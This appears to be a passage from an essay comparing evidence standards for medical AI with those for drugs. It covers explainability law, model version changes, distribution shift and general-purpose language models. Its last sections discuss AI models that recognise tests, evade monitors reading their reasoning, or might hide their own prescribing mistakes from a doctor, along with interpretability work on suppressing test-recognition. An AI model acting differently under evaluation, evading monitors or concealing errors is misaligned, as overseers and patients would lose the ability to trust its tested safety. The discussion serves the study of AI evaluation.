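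American law does give explanation a role. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them. This exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. The FDA's non-binding transparency principles of June 2024 also encourage makers to tell users how a device reaches its results, when that information is available.

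The 2016 law in effect lets an explanation replace a regulator's review. That is reasonable if doctors use the explanation to catch mistakes, but in most experiments that tested this, explanations did little to help people reject wrong advice. A doctor's ability to review the basis for a recommendation is therefore a poor substitute for evidence that such recommendations are usually right.

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, makers of medical software have to show that its output is linked to the patient's condition, that the software computes it accurately, and that it is useful in the intended setting. They can often do this without a randomised trial. An independent body checks the evidence for most AI devices before they go on sale, and makers have to keep collecting evidence afterwards.

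The EU's AI Act adds further duties for these devices, including representative training data and human oversight. Kourounis and colleagues interpret it as requiring systems "to be explainable", but the text requires only enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and it does not prescribe a method. A clear account of what a score means and how often it is wrong might be enough. Kourounis and colleagues expected the Act to apply to medical devices from August 2027. An amendment that came into force in July 2026, described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028.

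### The tested version and the version on sale

Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, but AI companies replace their models continually. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. The last participants joined in December 2022, and the researchers then had to wait two years to count the interval cancers. By December 2024 the manufacturer was selling version 2.1, which had a different architecture and more training data. The final results, published in January 2026, therefore described a version that hospitals had reason to replace.

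*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara on 117,709 stored examinations from Norway. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10.

| Share that received the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers that radiologists found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
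| 200 interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| 3,071 false alarms by radiologists | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version was better overall, but not in every respect. It gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but also to more of the images that had worried them and turned out to be harmless. It was no better with interval cancers. The percentage with the top score barely changed, but 23 of these cancers moved up to that score and 24 moved down from it. Eleven of the cancers found at screening also lost their top score, including three that both radiologists had considered suspicious. If a hospital uses the score to decide which mammograms need a second reader, these differences can affect whether a particular woman's mammogram gets one. A study of stored images cannot show whether radiologists using the new version would find more cancers or raise more false alarms.

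Drug makers face a milder form of this problem when they change how they manufacture a tablet. They can show that the new tablet delivers the same amount of the drug into the blood at the same speed, and should therefore have the same effects, without repeating the trial that showed it saves lives. AI has no such measure. Two versions of a model can have the same AUC but make mistakes on different patients. An explanation could perhaps serve this purpose if researchers could show that both versions rely on the same signs of disease, but nobody has established that such a match guarantees similar results.

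Regulators have partly adapted their rules. In December 2022 the US Congress allowed makers to submit a plan describing future changes to a device and how they will test those changes, and the FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release the planned updates without a new application. This suits a yearly update better than a system that learns continually from its patients. Kourounis and colleagues point out that current rules are written for a "locked" model, which changes only when its maker releases a new version, and leave open how to regulate models that keep learning.

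### When the patients or the machines change

Scanners and record-keeping vary more between hospitals than human bodies do, so distribution shift is usually a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. But it can affect drugs too, as when bacterial resistance to streptomycin made an old trial result out of date.

Boge and Mosig add a theoretical reason for caution, the no-free-lunch theorem. According to this theorem, all learning algorithms have the same average error on cases outside their training data if every logically possible relation between inputs and labels counts equally. An algorithm can therefore do well on such cases only if its built-in assumptions suit the problem. Boge and Mosig propose testing those assumptions by testing an explanation of the algorithm's output.

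The theorem is correct, but it applies to drugs as much as to AI. The possibilities it counts include worlds where future tumours look nothing like today's, and doctors could not predict anything from a drug trial in such a world either. In practice, doctors have to assume that new patients resemble earlier ones in the relevant respects, but with an opaque model they may not know which respects are relevant.

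### One model with countless uses

Doctors may use a drug for more than one purpose, but there are few enough purposes for each new one to have its own trial. A general-purpose language model can summarise a patient's notes, suggest a diagnosis, check a dose and answer a worried parent's questions. Nobody can list all its purposes in advance, because users keep inventing new ones.

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies of language models in medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and most of the rest used simulated situations or exam questions. Only 19 of the 4,609 were prospective randomised trials, about one in 240, and at least a quarter had a sample smaller than 30.

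Results on one task may not carry over even to a very similar one. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered medical test questions without changing the reasoning needed to answer them. The accuracy of leading models fell, in some cases by more than a third. In other studies, models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or revise a decision as new details emerged. These studies date from 2025, and Microsoft's MAI-DxO has since done very well on cases where it had to ask for information. But a newer model's success on one type of question doesn't show how it will handle another.

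A partial solution is to test products instead of models. A company could build a tool that only checks doses, freeze its instructions and model version, and test it in a trial like any other device. The drug standards then apply almost unchanged. They do not cover cases where a doctor pastes a patient's history into an ordinary chatbot, which its maker may never have offered as a medical device.

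### Models that recognise a test

Patients and doctors may behave differently in a trial, but a pill's chemical effects are the same as in ordinary use. Some AI models, by contrast, can detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs that this model detected it was being evaluated. This weakens the usual inference from test results to behaviour in use, although it does not prove that the model behaves differently when it is not being tested, and the finding is not specific to diagnosis.

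Suppose a model recognises 80% of its test cases as tests. It makes a harmful error in 1% of the cases it recognises and in 10% of those it takes to be real. The test will show:

measured error rate = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the model takes every case on a ward to be real, its error rate there will be 10%. A larger test would not reveal this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the error rate under test conditions. With 10,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.5% to 3.1%. External validation would not reveal it either if the model recognised the tests at every hospital.

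Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised laboratory emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only then. Researchers noticed the fraud by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn during training to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it.

The medical equivalent of measuring on the road is a randomised trial in ordinary care. In such a trial it matters much less whether the model detects that it is being tested, because the cases are real and the researchers count what happens to the patients. The problem hardly arises with ordinary image classifiers such as Transpara. But for situations too rare or too dangerous to try on patients, developers still depend on simulations, which a model may recognise. They would need a simulation, for example, to test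 whether a model that manages prescriptions would hide its own mistake from a doctor.

Some researchers hope that explanations of a model's internal workings could fill this gap. Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough, since GPT-6.2 Astra's system card also reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Researchers could instead use mechanistic interpretability to look for the internal activity that accompanies recognising a test, suppress it, and rerun the test. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some tests the model misbehaved more often after the change. The ordinary test results had therefore been somewhat too favourable, and more tests of the same kind would not have shown this.

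Sceptics can reply that this only replaces one uncertain inference with another. Suppressing the activity may disturb other parts of the model, so the altered model may not behave as the original does on a ward. Researchers may also miss some of the ways a model represents a test, since current methods explain only part of what happens inside it. To confirm that the suppression worked, they would have to compare the altered model's behaviour with the original's in real use, which is what they didn't know to begin with.

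The sceptics' objection counts more against a reassuring result than against a worrying one. Suppose a model starts to hide mistakes when researchers suppress its recognition that it is being tested. If suppressing unrelated activity to the same degree has no such effect, a hospital has good reason not to give the model control of prescriptions. If the model's behaviour doesn't change when its recognition of the test is suppressed, the model may be safe, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong activity. The hospital would still have to introduce it gradually, with a pharmacist checking its prescriptions, and see what it does.
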